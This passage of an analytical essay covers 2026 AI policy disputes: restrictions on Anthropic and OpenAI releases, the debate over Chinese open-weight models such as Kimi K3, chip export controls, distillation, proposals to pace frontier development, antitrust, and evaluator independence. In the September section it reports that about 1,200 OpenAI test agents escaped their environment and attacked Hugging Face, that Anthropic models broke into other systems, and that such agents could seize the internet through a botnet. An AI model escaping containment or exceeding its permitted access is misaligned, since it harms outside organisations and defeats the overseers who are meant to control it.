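OpenAI faced a similar restriction that month. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the government asked it to limit GPT-5.6, its latest model, to vetted partners. *Dario Altman*, from Tech Trenches, an opinion blog hostile to both companies, describes a release on 26 June to roughly twenty organisations, whose names OpenAI had submitted and the government had approved one by one. Sam Altman said that the arrangement shouldn't become the norm.

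The June order did not require any of this. OpenAI could in principle have refused, but the Commerce Department had just taken its rival's best models off the market. Officials also had about five weeks left to decide what counted as a covered frontier model. Neither restriction therefore rested on a threshold that a developer could have checked in advance, which left developers with a poor basis for planning releases.

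### Bound first, or objecting once bound

The events of June 2026 can be read in the developers' favour. The government restricted two leading companies and left their challengers alone. Kimi K2.7 stayed on the market although Anthropic had found that it could identify the same flaws as Fable 5. Anthropic's customers had to go elsewhere, some presumably to competitors. If the leaders had hoped to get their challengers regulated by talking about danger, they had failed badly.

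That reading proves less than it seems to. Neither company had asked for an export-control directive or a customer list, so the episode doesn't show what they were seeking. It does show that developers take a commercial risk when they warn about their own models, which people who make the accusation tend to leave out.

Tech Trenches argues instead that Altman and Amodei spent years telling Congress that frontier models were too dangerous to release freely, then complained when the government agreed. Altman's position has changed since his 2023 testimony. But he had already turned against pre-release approval in May 2025, a year before it affected GPT-5.6, so the new restriction did not cause the change.

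The charge fits Anthropic less well, because it had argued against this kind of procedure beforehand. Its framework, published two days before the directive, called for stated grounds, equal treatment and court review. According to Anthropic, the directive offered none of these. The directive also would not have met the framework's conditions for blocking a model, since the known facts include neither a missing report nor an evaluator's finding of catastrophic risk. Even if Anthropic wanted the framework's limits because they would have kept Fable 5 on sale, as a sceptic may argue, it did not drop its request for a blocking power after the experience. On 30 June it again called for "strong regulation" that applied equally to all frontier developers.

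### Timing, coverage, cost and conduct

The critics have a good case on timing. Amodei said in June that Anthropic had mostly asked for transparency until then because the risks were not clear enough for precise rules, and that Mythos Preview had changed this, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. But he had already asked Congress for mandatory tests in July 2023, when Anthropic was a challenger. The company returned to that stronger demand only after it had the leading model and its safeguards. The timing is still not conclusive, because the discovery of thousands of serious flaws was a real new reason to act.

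The proposed law covered no small companies, and nearly all the rivals it covered had at least as much money as Anthropic. As in California, a smaller developer could later grow past the threshold, though the yearly review might correct that. Anthropic's restriction on Fable 5, by contrast, could affect a laboratory of any size that tried to build a frontier model with Claude's help.

The disclosure duties would have required little of Anthropic compared with the work of making a Mythos-class model safe enough to sell. The company doubled the number of staff working on its cybersecurity safeguards in the month before launch by moving people from other teams, and internal and outside testers spent thousands of hours attacking those safeguards. A company that reached the same level a year later would need a comparable effort to satisfy an evaluator, though the work might be easier by then because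 methods spread.

Anthropic kept asking for a blocking power after losing 18 days of sales of its best model in the month it filed for a stock-market listing. That counts in its favour, although a law with court review would also have protected it from another sudden shutdown. Its treatment of competing developers counts against it, because it kept the restriction even though it gave up the secrecy within two days of the protest.

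## The July 2026 dispute over Chinese open-weight models

Moonshot AI, a Beijing start-up, released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, two weeks after Fable 5 went back on sale. K3 came close to the best American models on many tests and cost less, and its weights were due out by 27 July. The American government had just held up releases by Anthropic and OpenAI. Moonshot did not submit K3 for the voluntary White House review, according to thezvi's *On Kimi K3*.

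Until then, the accusation against the leading developers had mostly concerned possible future challengers. This dispute involved an existing one, and Mint reports that American companies were already turning to cheaper Chinese models in large numbers. OpenAI's and Anthropic's requests to Washington about it are therefore useful evidence for judging the accusation.

### How good K3 was

K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, more than any earlier open-weight model, but uses only about 50 billion of them for each token. On GDPval-AA v2, a test based on tasks from 44 occupations, it scored 1,687. Fable 5 scored 1,815, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol about 1,748 and Claude Opus 4.8 1,600, according to News Anyway. Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026) reports that K3 beat both Fable 5 and Sol in blind comparisons of front-end coding, which produces the parts of a website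 that visitors see. Moonshot said that K3 still trailed those two models overall.

Moonshot charged $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. Axios put K3's cost roughly 40 per cent below that of its American competitors. If that refers to the price per token, K3 is no longer cheaper once it needs about 1.7 times as many tokens for the same job (1 / 0.6 ≈ 1.7). It may well need that many. Semafor found after a week that K3 used far more tokens than American models and cost more to run than Fable 5 on one word-puzzle test.

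Estimates of how far open-weight models trailed the best closed ones ranged from about four to eight months. Epoch AI put the gap at four months. A preliminary, unofficial calculation on its capabilities index placed K3 six months behind OpenAI and Anthropic. The UK government's AI Security Institute had tested earlier open-weight models on short cybersecurity tasks and found a gap of four to seven months, down from six to ten the year before. On a longer simulated attack, the best of those models got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older.

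K3 also illustrates what a compute threshold can miss. It has 50 billion active parameters, so by the 6ND formula it would reach California's threshold of 10^26 FLOP only after about 333 trillion training tokens, about 21 times the number the formula implies for Llama 3.1 405B. Later training adds to the total, but K3 is probably still below that threshold. It would cross the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP at about 33 trillion tokens, so it could be above or below that one.

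### A prediction that sounded like advice

Dean Ball, who had called Anthropic's hidden restriction on Fable 5 "secret sabotage" in June, joined OpenAI in July as head of strategic futures. On 17 July he posted six observations about K3 on X, which thezvi reprints in full. He thought K3 was a very good model and that distillation could not explain away its performance.

Ball also called open-weight models "inherently decelerationist". He argued that companies spend billions on frontier models expecting to earn the money back, and a free model that is nearly as good makes this harder. If such models came to dominate, he expected the state to provide AI as public infrastructure, which he called "full AI communism". Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) replied that both claims rest on a misunderstanding of how markets create value. Open models can also speed up progress at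 the frontier, since everyone can build on them. Ball's argument was about investment, so it gives no safety reason to restrict open models.

The dispute arose from a passage in which Ball guessed that the US administration would eventually realize that its best strategy was to create "large amounts of regulatory risk" around the use of Chinese open-weight models. He thought a ban would be unnecessary. Agencies could issue informal guidance, such as a Federal Reserve bulletin about possible backdoors, which "needn't be that well justified", and regulated companies would then avoid the models. Too much risk would deter the big cloud companies and drive start-ups to "sketchier providers", so he assumed that officials would aim for something like a "happy middle ground".

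David Sacks, by then co-chair of the president's council of science advisers, answered on 19 July. He wrote that "the weaponization of regulatory uncertainty as a competitive tool should be completely unacceptable" and suggested that Ball had confessed to a strategy of regulatory capture. He also said the leading closed labs wanted the government to "eliminate their open source competition", and named Anthropic alongside OpenAI, although Anthropic had nothing to do with the post.

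Ball then said that he had been making a prediction, not a recommendation, and OpenAI said that his comments did not reflect its official positions. His wording mostly supports him. He wrote "I would guess" and "I'd assume", and in the same post he said he might be fine with open release of models as risky as K3. But he described in some detail how to carry out the strategy well, and a reader could understandably take that as advice from an OpenAI policy executive.

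The post is weak evidence of OpenAI's intentions because Ball had worked there for less than three weeks and had made similar comments before he joined. Officials also already had the idea. According to Mint, they had spent the past year considering trade blacklists, security warnings and an executive order aimed at open models.

### The companies' letter

On 24 July Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, used his first post on X to share an open letter defending open-weight models. Lichtenberg (2026) counted 25 companies backing it that day. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) gives the full text, which asks policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions on open models". The letter concedes that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", because developers lose control of the weights once they release them and modified copies are hard to trace.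 But it argues that defenders need models as capable as the ones attackers use.

More than 270 companies and organisations had signed by 3 August, including Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, SpaceX, Mistral, Hugging Face and Andreessen Horowitz. OpenAI and Google signed over the first weekend, which left Anthropic as the only frontier developer to decline, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026).

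Many of the signatories had money at stake. Forlini (2026), in *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available*, notes that Nvidia sells the chips on which open models run, while OpenAI and Anthropic are trying to depend on it less. Replit, a coding company that builds on other developers' models, wants them to be cheap. The letter also asks the government to expand access to computing for start-ups and researchers. Ball wrote that while he was in government, supporters of open models lobbied him for a federally funded data centre costing tens or hundreds of billions of dollars, so that start-ups could train models at a subsidy and give them away. Anthropic protected its business by refusing to sign, as Nvidia and Replit did by signing.

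### What OpenAI said and what it reportedly did

OpenAI's public statements that week were consistent. A spokesperson told Axios (*OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models*, 2026) that advances in Chinese open-weight models "are not an argument against openness" but show that the country needs a national framework for evaluating new models quickly and managing their risks. The company did not explain how the framework would treat open models. On 23 July its president, Greg Brockman, told journalists that "having more models is a good thing", though Forlini notes that he stopped short of directly opposing a ban. OpenAI signed the letter a few days later.

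Reports of its private lobbying give a different impression. Palazzolo and Efrati write in *OpenAI and Anthropic Are Quietly Teaming Up in Washington* that both companies were raising alarms about Chinese open models and wanted to make sure that trailing competitors, such as Meta and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI, had to go through government reviews. According to The Decoder's *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions*, The New York Times reported that the two companies were privately lobbying to restrict Chinese open models. A later Times article said they had pushed for restrictions on national security grounds. These accounts rely largely on unnamed sources, and the Times is suing OpenAI over copyright.

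Whether the reports contradict OpenAI's public position depends on what "restrict" meant. Asking officials to review every capable model, including Chinese ones, would fit OpenAI's call for a national framework, but asking for sanctions or a ban on hosting the Chinese models would conflict with the letter it signed. The published accounts do not settle which it asked for. In its public statements, OpenAI opposes using K3 as a reason to restrict openness and supports government evaluation. Those statements are the best guide to its position unless drafts or messages show something else.

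The reported lobbying about Meta and SpaceXAI fits the accusation more closely, because two companies that already faced government reviews wanted less advanced rivals to face them too. But both rivals could easily afford a review, and it would be odd to exempt a company with Meta's resources once its models were equally capable.

### Amodei's reply

Amodei answered on 27 July in a post that Anthropic published under its own name. He wrote that "Anthropic has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models" and called open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He argued that forbidding American businesses to use Chinese models would shield American AI companies from competition but would not stop people who wanted to do harm, because few such people run legitimate American businesses.

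His main fear was that an authoritarian government would build more powerful models than the United States and use them for military dominance or repression. That danger did not depend on whether the weights were open, and the worst case might even be a model trained in secret for the Chinese army. He also worried that people would use powerful models for cyber or biological attacks, and thought open models could increase this risk.

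Amodei asked for tighter controls on chip exports to China, action against large-scale distillation, and mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed. Less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities, would be exempt from the tests. In 2023 he had told the Senate much the same about open models.

He disagreed with the letter's claim that openness helps defenders more than attackers, and thought the opposite at least as likely, so he did not sign it. In biology, he wrote, a capable model might let someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon with materials that are easy to get, while producing and distributing a defence takes years.

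Amodei's denial is accurate as far as Anthropic's public proposals go, but he denied only that he wanted a ban on open-weight models "as a category". A mandatory test, backed by the blocking power Anthropic had requested in June, could still stop the most capable open models one at a time. When the Times asked about private lobbying, Anthropic declined to comment.

Amodei's plan also has a gap, because an American agency could not stop Moonshot from publishing weights in Beijing. If K3 failed the test, the agency could only keep American companies from hosting or using it, a measure Amodei had just called useless against bad actors. He conceded that testing would have to be global to work and would need the Chinese government to take part. He thought it might, because China has its own reasons to fear biological weapons. Until China agreed, the test would have shielded American developers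 from Chinese competition more reliably than it prevented attacks.

| Company | Public position, July 2026 | Reported private activity | What it stood to gain or lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Signed the letter; wanted a national framework for evaluating models | Lobbied to restrict Chinese open models and for reviews of Meta and SpaceXAI | Cheaper rivals threatened its prices; a framework would also bind its own releases |
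| Anthropic | Did not sign; wanted chip controls, action on distillation and tests for all capable models | The same lobbying as OpenAI | Same price threat; lost goodwill by standing alone; tests would also bind its own releases |
| Google | Signed; Demis Hassabis proposed a testing body for the industry | Helped other companies prepare the case for open models | Sells closed models but also publishes open ones and hosts other companies' |
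| Nvidia | Led the letter | Organised the opposition to restrictions | Open models bring it chip customers; export controls cost it sales |

### Why the same test weighs more on open models

Suppose two developers finish models with the same ability to help someone make a pathogen. One sells access through its own servers. That developer uses a classifier to block dangerous requests, watches for suspicious accounts and can switch the model off. An evaluator tests the model with these protections in place and finds the risk acceptable.

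The other developer wants to publish the weights. Its evaluator has to assume that somebody will remove the safeguards, which takes a tiny share of the computing used in the original training. No provider will monitor how that person uses the model, and the developer cannot recall the copies. The model fails because the evaluator has to judge it on its raw ability alone.

Anthropic's June proposal would produce this result, because the agency could act if a catastrophic risk remained even with the safeguards working. But Anthropic also suggested limits on the agency, including that it treat equally capable models equally. The outcome depends on whether the two models in the example count as equally capable, which is unclear from the wording.

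A failed test also leaves the publisher of an open model with fewer options. Anthropic got Fable 5 back on sale in 18 days, partly by training a new classifier, whereas the publisher of an open model can fix only the next version.

People who favour the test reply that it burdens some developers more because their models pose more danger. A rule that ignored this difference would make the first developer guard an ability that the second could give away. K3 seems to have had few protections. Thezvi found no sign of explicit safeguards against misuse and cited one user's report that it had none for biology. On GeneBench-Pro, a test of judgement in computational biology, K3 beat Opus and GPT-5.5, which no earlier open model had come close to doing. Thezvi guessed that there was a 10 per cent chance that people would regret K3's release and a 2 per cent chance that it was a serious mistake.

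The objection is that someone should first show how much danger an open model adds to what attackers can already do with other models and tools. The letter calls for protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms". There was little evidence that K3 added danger in cybersecurity, since it was well behind the leading American models at finding software flaws. In the month's most alarming attack, models from OpenAI, a closed developer, broke into Hugging Face. In connection with that incident, Just Security refers to the superiority of open-weight systems for defence, though it says the implications are still unclear. Sacks passed on a claim that K3 had completed a defensive task that both Fable 5 and Sol refused.

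This objection is persuasive for K3 but weaker as a general rule. If officials wait for demonstrable harm before acting, a developer can still withdraw a closed model but cannot recall an open one. That is a good reason to test models before release, and the two sides were closer on testing than the argument on X suggested. The letter called for rigorous evaluation of open models, and Amodei wrote that whether they are more dangerous should be settled by testing "rather than be decided in advance".

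They had not settled what happens when a test is inconclusive, which is likely to be common. Anthropic faced this with Claude Opus 4 in 2025 and added safeguards. The publisher of an open model can only delay the release or keep the weights private, so a rule that treats every inconclusive result as a failure would come close to banning the most capable open models. Amodei mentioned research on training methods that might make open models safer, and if these work, the burden on publishers will shrink.

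### Chips and distillation

The other two measures in Amodei's post would restrict other companies and require nothing new of Anthropic.

Export controls stop companies from selling advanced chips to China. Amodei argued that more capable models need more computing power and that China can make only a limited number of good chips itself, so it cannot overtake American developers without American chips. Anthropic sells no chips, so it doesn't lose sales as Nvidia does, and the controls reduce the computing power available to developers like Moonshot. Anthropic spent nearly $2 million in the second quarter of 2026 on lobbying on subjects including export controls, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026).

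Amodei had already asked Congress to secure the chip supply in 2023, so Anthropic did not invent this demand to deal with K3. The argument about secret military models would also justify the controls even if no Chinese company ever sold AI services in America. But the controls hold back Anthropic's strongest foreign competitors and do Anthropic almost no harm, so its support for them is weak evidence either way about its sincerity.

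Distillation is harder to judge because nobody outside Moonshot knows how much it contributed to K3. Michael Kratsios, the head of the White House science office, accused Moonshot of distilling Fable 5, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent raised the possibility of sanctions. Moonshot said its gains came from changes to the model's architecture. One tester found that K3 claimed to be Claude about one time in ten, which suggests that its training data included text written by Claude. Gavin Leech, whom thezvi quotes, guessed that distilling Claude accounted for 15 per cent of K3's unusual gains on tests. Fable 5 had been on general sale for less than three weeks in total before K3 came out, so Moonshot could have copied from it only late in training.

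The letter defends distillation as an ordinary technique but accepts targeted legal action against people who unlawfully extract value from closed models, a passage Amodei endorsed in his post. Advocates of open models told Axios they feared officials would go further and treat distillation as theft of intellectual property, which could lead to restrictions even on models built without it. The entrepreneur Suhail Doshi called the complaint about distillation "total BS", saying that American developers had trained on humanity's data without paying for it.

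The leading developers acted against distillation without waiting for a law. Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reports that the three companies had been sharing information about it through an industry body since April. In September Anthropic said it had seen nearly 200 million exchanges with Claude linked to suspected distillation campaigns by Alibaba, Moonshot, Z.AI and others. It then stopped users from editing a conversation's history, which had helped them extract Claude's reasoning, according to Zhou's *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (2026). Any company whose product can be copied this way would do the same, whatever its views on safety.

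### What the governments did

The Decoder's *Silicon Valley’s rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans* summarises the Times' account, in which senior White House officials discussed sanctions, a trade blacklist and a ban on American cloud companies doing business with Chinese makers of open models. After the outcry from Silicon Valley, they backed off and turned to making American models more competitive. By mid-October, Zhou writes, the government had not blacklisted any of the Chinese companies over distillation or issued a comprehensive policy on it.

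A ban might not have survived in court. Interconnected cites the export-control expert Peter Harrell, who thinks it is unclear whether judges would let the government prohibit the use of weights that anyone can download without a contract. K3's licence may have left it less protected from such restrictions, because the licence creates a legal relationship between Moonshot and the companies that host the model, and officials could try to restrict that relationship.

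The government did act on chips. A Commerce Department rule that took effect on 19 November requires overseas data centres to get a licence before renting large amounts of advanced American computing power to companies headquartered in China. Some operators already doing so must get permission by 17 February 2027 to continue, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026). The rule closes one of the workarounds Amodei complained about in July.

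Moonshot relies heavily on rented overseas computing. People familiar with the company told Reuters that the time between its major releases could grow from six months to a year or more, and that Kimi K4 might not appear until about the middle of 2027. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, which carries the Reuters report, adds that better safeguards against distillation had already delayed Z.AI's next flagship model. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA that blocking distillation first hurts the fine-tuning of smaller updates, while losing computing power hurts the large pre-training runs behind a new flagship.

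Beijing may end up restricting open weights itself. On 16 October it proposed export controls on 40 technologies, 23 of them related to AI, and ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) notes that companies had to start registering such exports at once. The draft also sets capability thresholds. According to Shivam's *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (2026), it covers models that took 10^26 FLOP to train, have at least two trillion parameters or rank among the world's top ten. K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, so it would be covered regardless of its training compute. The controls would not apply to access through a website or an API, the connection through which software sends requests to a model.

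### Old demands and a new rival

Anthropic asked for chip controls and compulsory tests in 2023 and for a power to block unsafe models in June 2026, five weeks before the appearance of K3, a rival model that these measures would have burdened. OpenAI called for a national framework after officials had limited its release of GPT-5.6, so it was asking for other developers to face restrictions it could no longer avoid.

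The tests would have exempted most start-ups but covered a model like K3, and they would have placed the greatest burden on developers that publish their best weights. Those could have included Meta and Mistral as well as Moonshot. This unequal burden is the strongest support for the critics in the dispute, even though it comes from a real difference between open and closed models. Chip controls and action against distillation were never meant to bind American frontier developers.

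Tests would have raised Anthropic's costs less than an open publisher's, because Anthropic already tested its models and could add safeguards afterwards. Anthropic did support a stricter version than OpenAI, its main competitor. A few weeks before the dispute, it endorsed a Massachusetts bill that required independent tests every six months and let the state sue companies that failed to comply. On 21 July, OpenAI endorsed a version without either provision.

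Anthropic also kept its position when every other frontier developer signed the letter, and it drew considerable hostility for doing so. But its stance never required it to give up an advantage over Moonshot. The company behaved consistently if its lobbyists asked only for what Amodei's post describes. If they asked for sanctions or a ban on hosting Chinese models, they were seeking the protection from competition that he said had never been his goal.

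## The September 2026 calls to slow frontier development

In July 2026 about 1,200 AI agents escaped the environment where OpenAI was testing their hacking skills, and hundreds of them attacked Hugging Face, according to Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*. Anthropic's models had also broken into other organisations' systems, in less serious incidents.

By mid-September both companies wanted binding rules for frontier developers, including themselves. OpenAI asked first, in a post on 9 September. Lehane called for "mandatory, capability-based national regulation" and urged Congress to pass it before adjourning. It would cover a "handful of well-resourced laboratories" and leave out start-ups, small developers and researchers far from the frontier. Those laboratories would face common tests, independent assessments, stronger cybersecurity duties and incident-reporting rules. Lehane also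 wanted shared measures of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors. He didn't specify in the post which capability would bring a company under the law.

OpenAI was already doing some of what Lehane wanted the law to require. It was monitoring everything its newest model, Astra, did, including the model's written reasoning, and it required models to pass an alignment evaluation before wider use inside the company. In August, OpenAI had asked California to impose a duty to monitor models, and Lehane wanted national law to include the same duty. He also called for international standards on when development should slow or stop, which went beyond OpenAI's existing practice.

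Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* three days later. He argued for slowing down because AI had been speeding up its own development since the summer, and because a group of agents as badly behaved as the one that attacked Hugging Face, but more capable, might take over the whole internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) within 6 to 12 months. He wanted developers to take enough time to make each model safe, and outsiders to confirm that they had, but he did not ask anyone to stop training models.

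Anthropic promised to admit embedded evaluators, who would have desks, badges and company computers. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) adds that they could publish their conclusions without Anthropic's editorial control. The company could remove sensitive information, but not findings that were only unflattering.

| | OpenAI, 9 September | Amodei, 12 September |
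|---|---|---|
| Its own company | Keep safeguards ahead of capabilities, and slow or stop work it cannot make safe | Admit embedded evaluators now, whatever rivals do |
| Other frontier developers | Help write industry standards, monitor their models and tell any organisation that a model breaks into | Admit evaluators too, then agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress |
| Governments | Pass a national law and work towards compatible international standards | Require evaluators, make coordination between companies lawful and negotiate with China |

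Infobae objects that Anthropic's only unilateral promise was to admit outside evaluators, and that any actual slowing depended on others. That is a fair description of Amodei's essay. Sam Altman agreed with Amodei and promised that OpenAI would admit evaluators too. Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis also expressed support, according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*.

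### "You guys are the frontier"

David Sacks replied on 13 September in a post that Townhall (2026) reprints. He argued that Anthropic and OpenAI had a duopoly at the frontier by any reasonable measure, and that by their own account their lead was growing. If their unreleased models frightened them, he said, they could slow down without anyone's permission. He added that they had selfish reasons to do so, because a damaging cyberattack would expose them to huge product-liability claims and customers disliked unpredictable models. Sacks said that making a slowdown conditional on their preferred regulation would look like blackmail. Unless they slowed down without it, he would regard the whole episode as another attempt at regulatory capture or an election-season "psyop".

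The usual reply is that if one company holds back, its competitors will undo the effect. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* describes a preprint from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute that models a race between two players. In one of the model's four outcomes, called Trust, both players would rather pause, but each fears that the other will carry on.

A small example with invented payoffs shows how this works. Each number is the value of an outcome to one company.

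| The company's choice | Its rival slows | Its rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Slow | 3 | 0 |
| Race | 2 | 1 |

If the company thinks its rival will slow with probability p, slowing is worth 3p on average and racing is worth 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p. Slowing is better only if p is above one half. Embedded evaluators could raise p, because they would tell each company whether the other was keeping its word. But if racing ahead of a rival that slows is worth 4 instead of 2, racing is worth 1 + 3p on average. That is always more than 3p, so only a binding rule would help.

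Sacks could answer that trust should be easy to arrange with only two companies at the frontier, but his argument is weak because the companies behind them could catch up. Estimates in July put the best open-weight models four to eight months behind the best closed ones. If the gap is four months and the followers keep their pace, they would need four months to catch a leader that stopped completely and eight months to catch one that worked at half speed. Amodei wanted to gain "an extra year or two" before models reached critical levels of capability. The two leaders could not gain that much time alone, unless their followers depended so heavily on copying them that the followers slowed too.

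Sacks's argument is stronger for short pauses, since OpenAI and Anthropic have both paused or delayed work without waiting for a law or an antitrust waiver. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, slowed other development and suspended work on Astra, according to Holland & Knight. Axios reported in August that the training pause had lasted two weeks. Anthropic later delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks to improve its security and alignment, according to a post by Amodei reprinted in Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026).

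Anthropic's six-week pause was about a third of a four-month lead, so the commercial risk was real but bearable. OpenAI had less choice, because its own agents had attacked another company. These pauses are weak evidence about a year-long slowdown, which nobody has tried.

Product liability is not enough either. A court can award damages only after the harm has happened, and plaintiffs can collect no more than the company owns, while Amodei feared damage of hundreds of billions of dollars. Sacks also accused the two companies of wanting an approval process that "supersedes" product liability. But Anthropic's June framework left room for lawsuits under state law, so the accusation does not fit it.

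### Would a slowdown be a cartel?

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, which critics had already cited against Project Glasswing, bans only unreasonable restraints of trade. Courts condemn some agreements, such as those to fix prices or restrict output, whatever their benefits. They judge most others under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits against the harm to competition. Holland & Knight warns that a court could treat a joint promise to slow development as a restriction on output, which a safety justification would probably not save. An agreement to fund safety research jointly, with each company setting its own timetable, would be much easier to defend.

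The Supreme Court rejected a similar defence in 1978. The National Society of Professional Engineers had forbidden its members to compete on price, arguing that cheap engineering would endanger the public. The Court said that anyone who thought competition itself was dangerous should ask Congress for an exemption. Amodei was therefore taking the course the Court had recommended when he asked for government help. At least for an agreement on pace, Sacks is wrong that the companies were only pretending to need that help.

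In a footnote, Amodei mentioned government mediation as an alternative to a waiver. The legal protection it offered would depend on its form. If Congress ordered every frontier developer to wait 60 days between two stages of training, each company would be obeying the law, and there would be no agreement to challenge. A meeting chaired by an official would give much less protection. In the Socony-Vacuum case of 1940, oil companies argued that federal officials had known about their scheme to support prices, and the Supreme Court held that such tacit approval gave them no immunity.

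Companies can also ask the Justice Department whether it would challenge a plan. Stanley Woodward, who runs its Antitrust Division, said that any frontier laboratory with a concern "would get a meeting", according to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*. The department's answer would not bind private plaintiffs, though a court might find it persuasive. A joint policy statement from 2014 reassures companies that share technical information about cyber threats, but it does not cover agreements about release dates or the speed of development.

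There is also no current general guidance on collaboration between competitors. The agencies withdrew their guidelines in December 2024 and had not replaced them by July 2026, AI Central reports. One submission suggested a market share of 25 per cent as the threshold for research collaborations. If Sacks is right that Anthropic and OpenAI form a duopoly, they would be well above it.

Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), said on 15 September that everyone should be "deeply suspicious" of companies that wanted both new regulation and an antitrust exemption. He said they were asking for "barriers to entry that will insulate their incumbency from challenge". He said he was speaking personally and did not name Anthropic. The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* also quotes Aidan Gomez, a co-founder of Cohere, who did not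 want a few companies with shared commercial interests to write the rules behind a waiver. Cohere competes with those companies, but his objection doesn't depend on that.

Ferguson was right to look at the two requests together. If only the leaders slow down, their followers gain on them, which a cartel would not normally want. If a law also holds the followers to the same pace, each company roughly keeps its place, and the leaders can sell their current models for longer before they have to pay for new ones. Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would give developers time "without sacrificing commercial advantage". He may only have meant that companies will not accept a slowdown that ruins them, but the phrase is more useful to his critics than any other in the essay.

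OpenAI was less worried about the law. Lehane said the company had been discussing safety with Anthropic and Google for several weeks and saw no need for a waiver to do so. This is compatible with Amodei's position, because discussing safety differs from agreeing on how fast to develop AI. Amodei had asked for a "narrow waiver" covering certain safety conversations. *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) reports that by 7 October AI companies had approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption for a coordinated slowdown. That seems a much larger request, although Amodei's plan had included limits on pace from the start.

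### Is METR independent?

Amodei named the nonprofit Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR) as an example of an embedded evaluator. Sacks called it "intertwined with Anthropic's investors and staff". If he was right, a law that put METR inside every frontier company would give people close to Anthropic access to its competitors' secrets.

METR says it takes no money from AI companies, a point The American Conservative notes in an article hostile to Dario Amodei. But the magazine alleges an indirect tie to Anthropic, reporting that the foundation Open Philanthropy supplied part of METR's funding. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei, Dario's sister.

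METR's statement about company money does not cover grants from a foundation, which is not an AI company. But the family connection does not give Anthropic control over METR. The tie would be serious if the grants made up a large part of METR's budget, or if Karnofsky had a say in them while he or his wife worked for Anthropic. An outsider would need to know the dates and amounts of the grants and who approved them to settle that.

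Hot Air makes the broader accusation that Anthropic, its investors or the effective altruism movement control, in one way or another, all the institutions Amodei's plan would rely on. Effective altruists try to work out how to do the most good, and many people in AI safety have belonged to the movement. Shared beliefs and friendships can affect which dangers an evaluator looks for, even if no money changes hands. But they are far from control, and a government that excluded everyone with such connections would have few experienced evaluators left.

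METR's conduct is better evidence of its independence than its social circle is. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, METR questioned the methods behind Anthropic's risk report, although it agreed that the risk was low. A captured evaluator would have had little reason to question the methods. METR also investigated OpenAI's agents after the Hugging Face attack and published an alarming account of them, which Amodei then cited in his essay. OpenAI was willing to admit evaluators, which suggests that it was not very worried about bias, though it had not promised to admit METR in particular.

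The American Conservative reports that Anthropic has since hired the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator for $1 billion over five years. Accenture has no obvious ties to the effective altruism movement, but receiving an average of $200 million a year from the company it evaluates is a much more direct conflict of interest than anything alleged about METR. Accounting firms have the same conflict when they audit the companies that pay them.

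An evaluator is independent if the developer cannot threaten its income, its appointment or its freedom to publish. Amodei's commitment covers publication, but Anthropic still chooses the evaluators. A law could fix this by having a public body assign them and pay them from a levy on covered developers. It should also require evaluators to disclose their donors and family ties, and bar their staff from moving straight into jobs at companies they have inspected. Anthropic's June framework already suggested random assignment in high-stakes cases.

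Rivals would also need more than one evaluator to choose from. ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk* refers to METR's "monopoly on trust" and raises the idea of jury duty for AI researchers. A rotating group of researchers would be harder to capture than a single organisation, though competitors might hesitate to show their training methods to people who would soon return to other laboratories.

### Alexander's rebuttal

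Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, answered the cynics on 15 October with three arguments in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (2026).

He begins with people who do not work for the leading companies. A 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers who had presented papers at large AI conferences, most of them academics, found that over half saw at least a 10 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the three researchers often called the godfathers of AI, now spend their time warning about this risk. Yann LeCun, the third, is not worried, and runs an AI company valued at $3 billion. Several employees have also given up money to speak out. Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September, probably losing millions of dollars in shares, because he thought the company was "gambling with our lives".

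Hinton worked at Google until 2023, so he is not quite the outsider Alexander's argument needs, but the survey and the resignations are hard to explain as corporate marketing. They are evidence that the fear is common and sincere. The survey had no question about who should bear the burden of regulation, and a researcher can believe in the danger and still think Anthropic's proposals are unfair.

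He next points out that Amodei took part in a long debate about the risks of superintelligence in October 2013, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed and when Amodei had no job in technology. In 2017, while working at OpenAI, Amodei said he hoped organisations building advanced AI could cooperate on safety. That year he hired Page Hedley, a former public-interest lawyer, who outlined a coalition of laboratories that would eventually coordinate with an international body.

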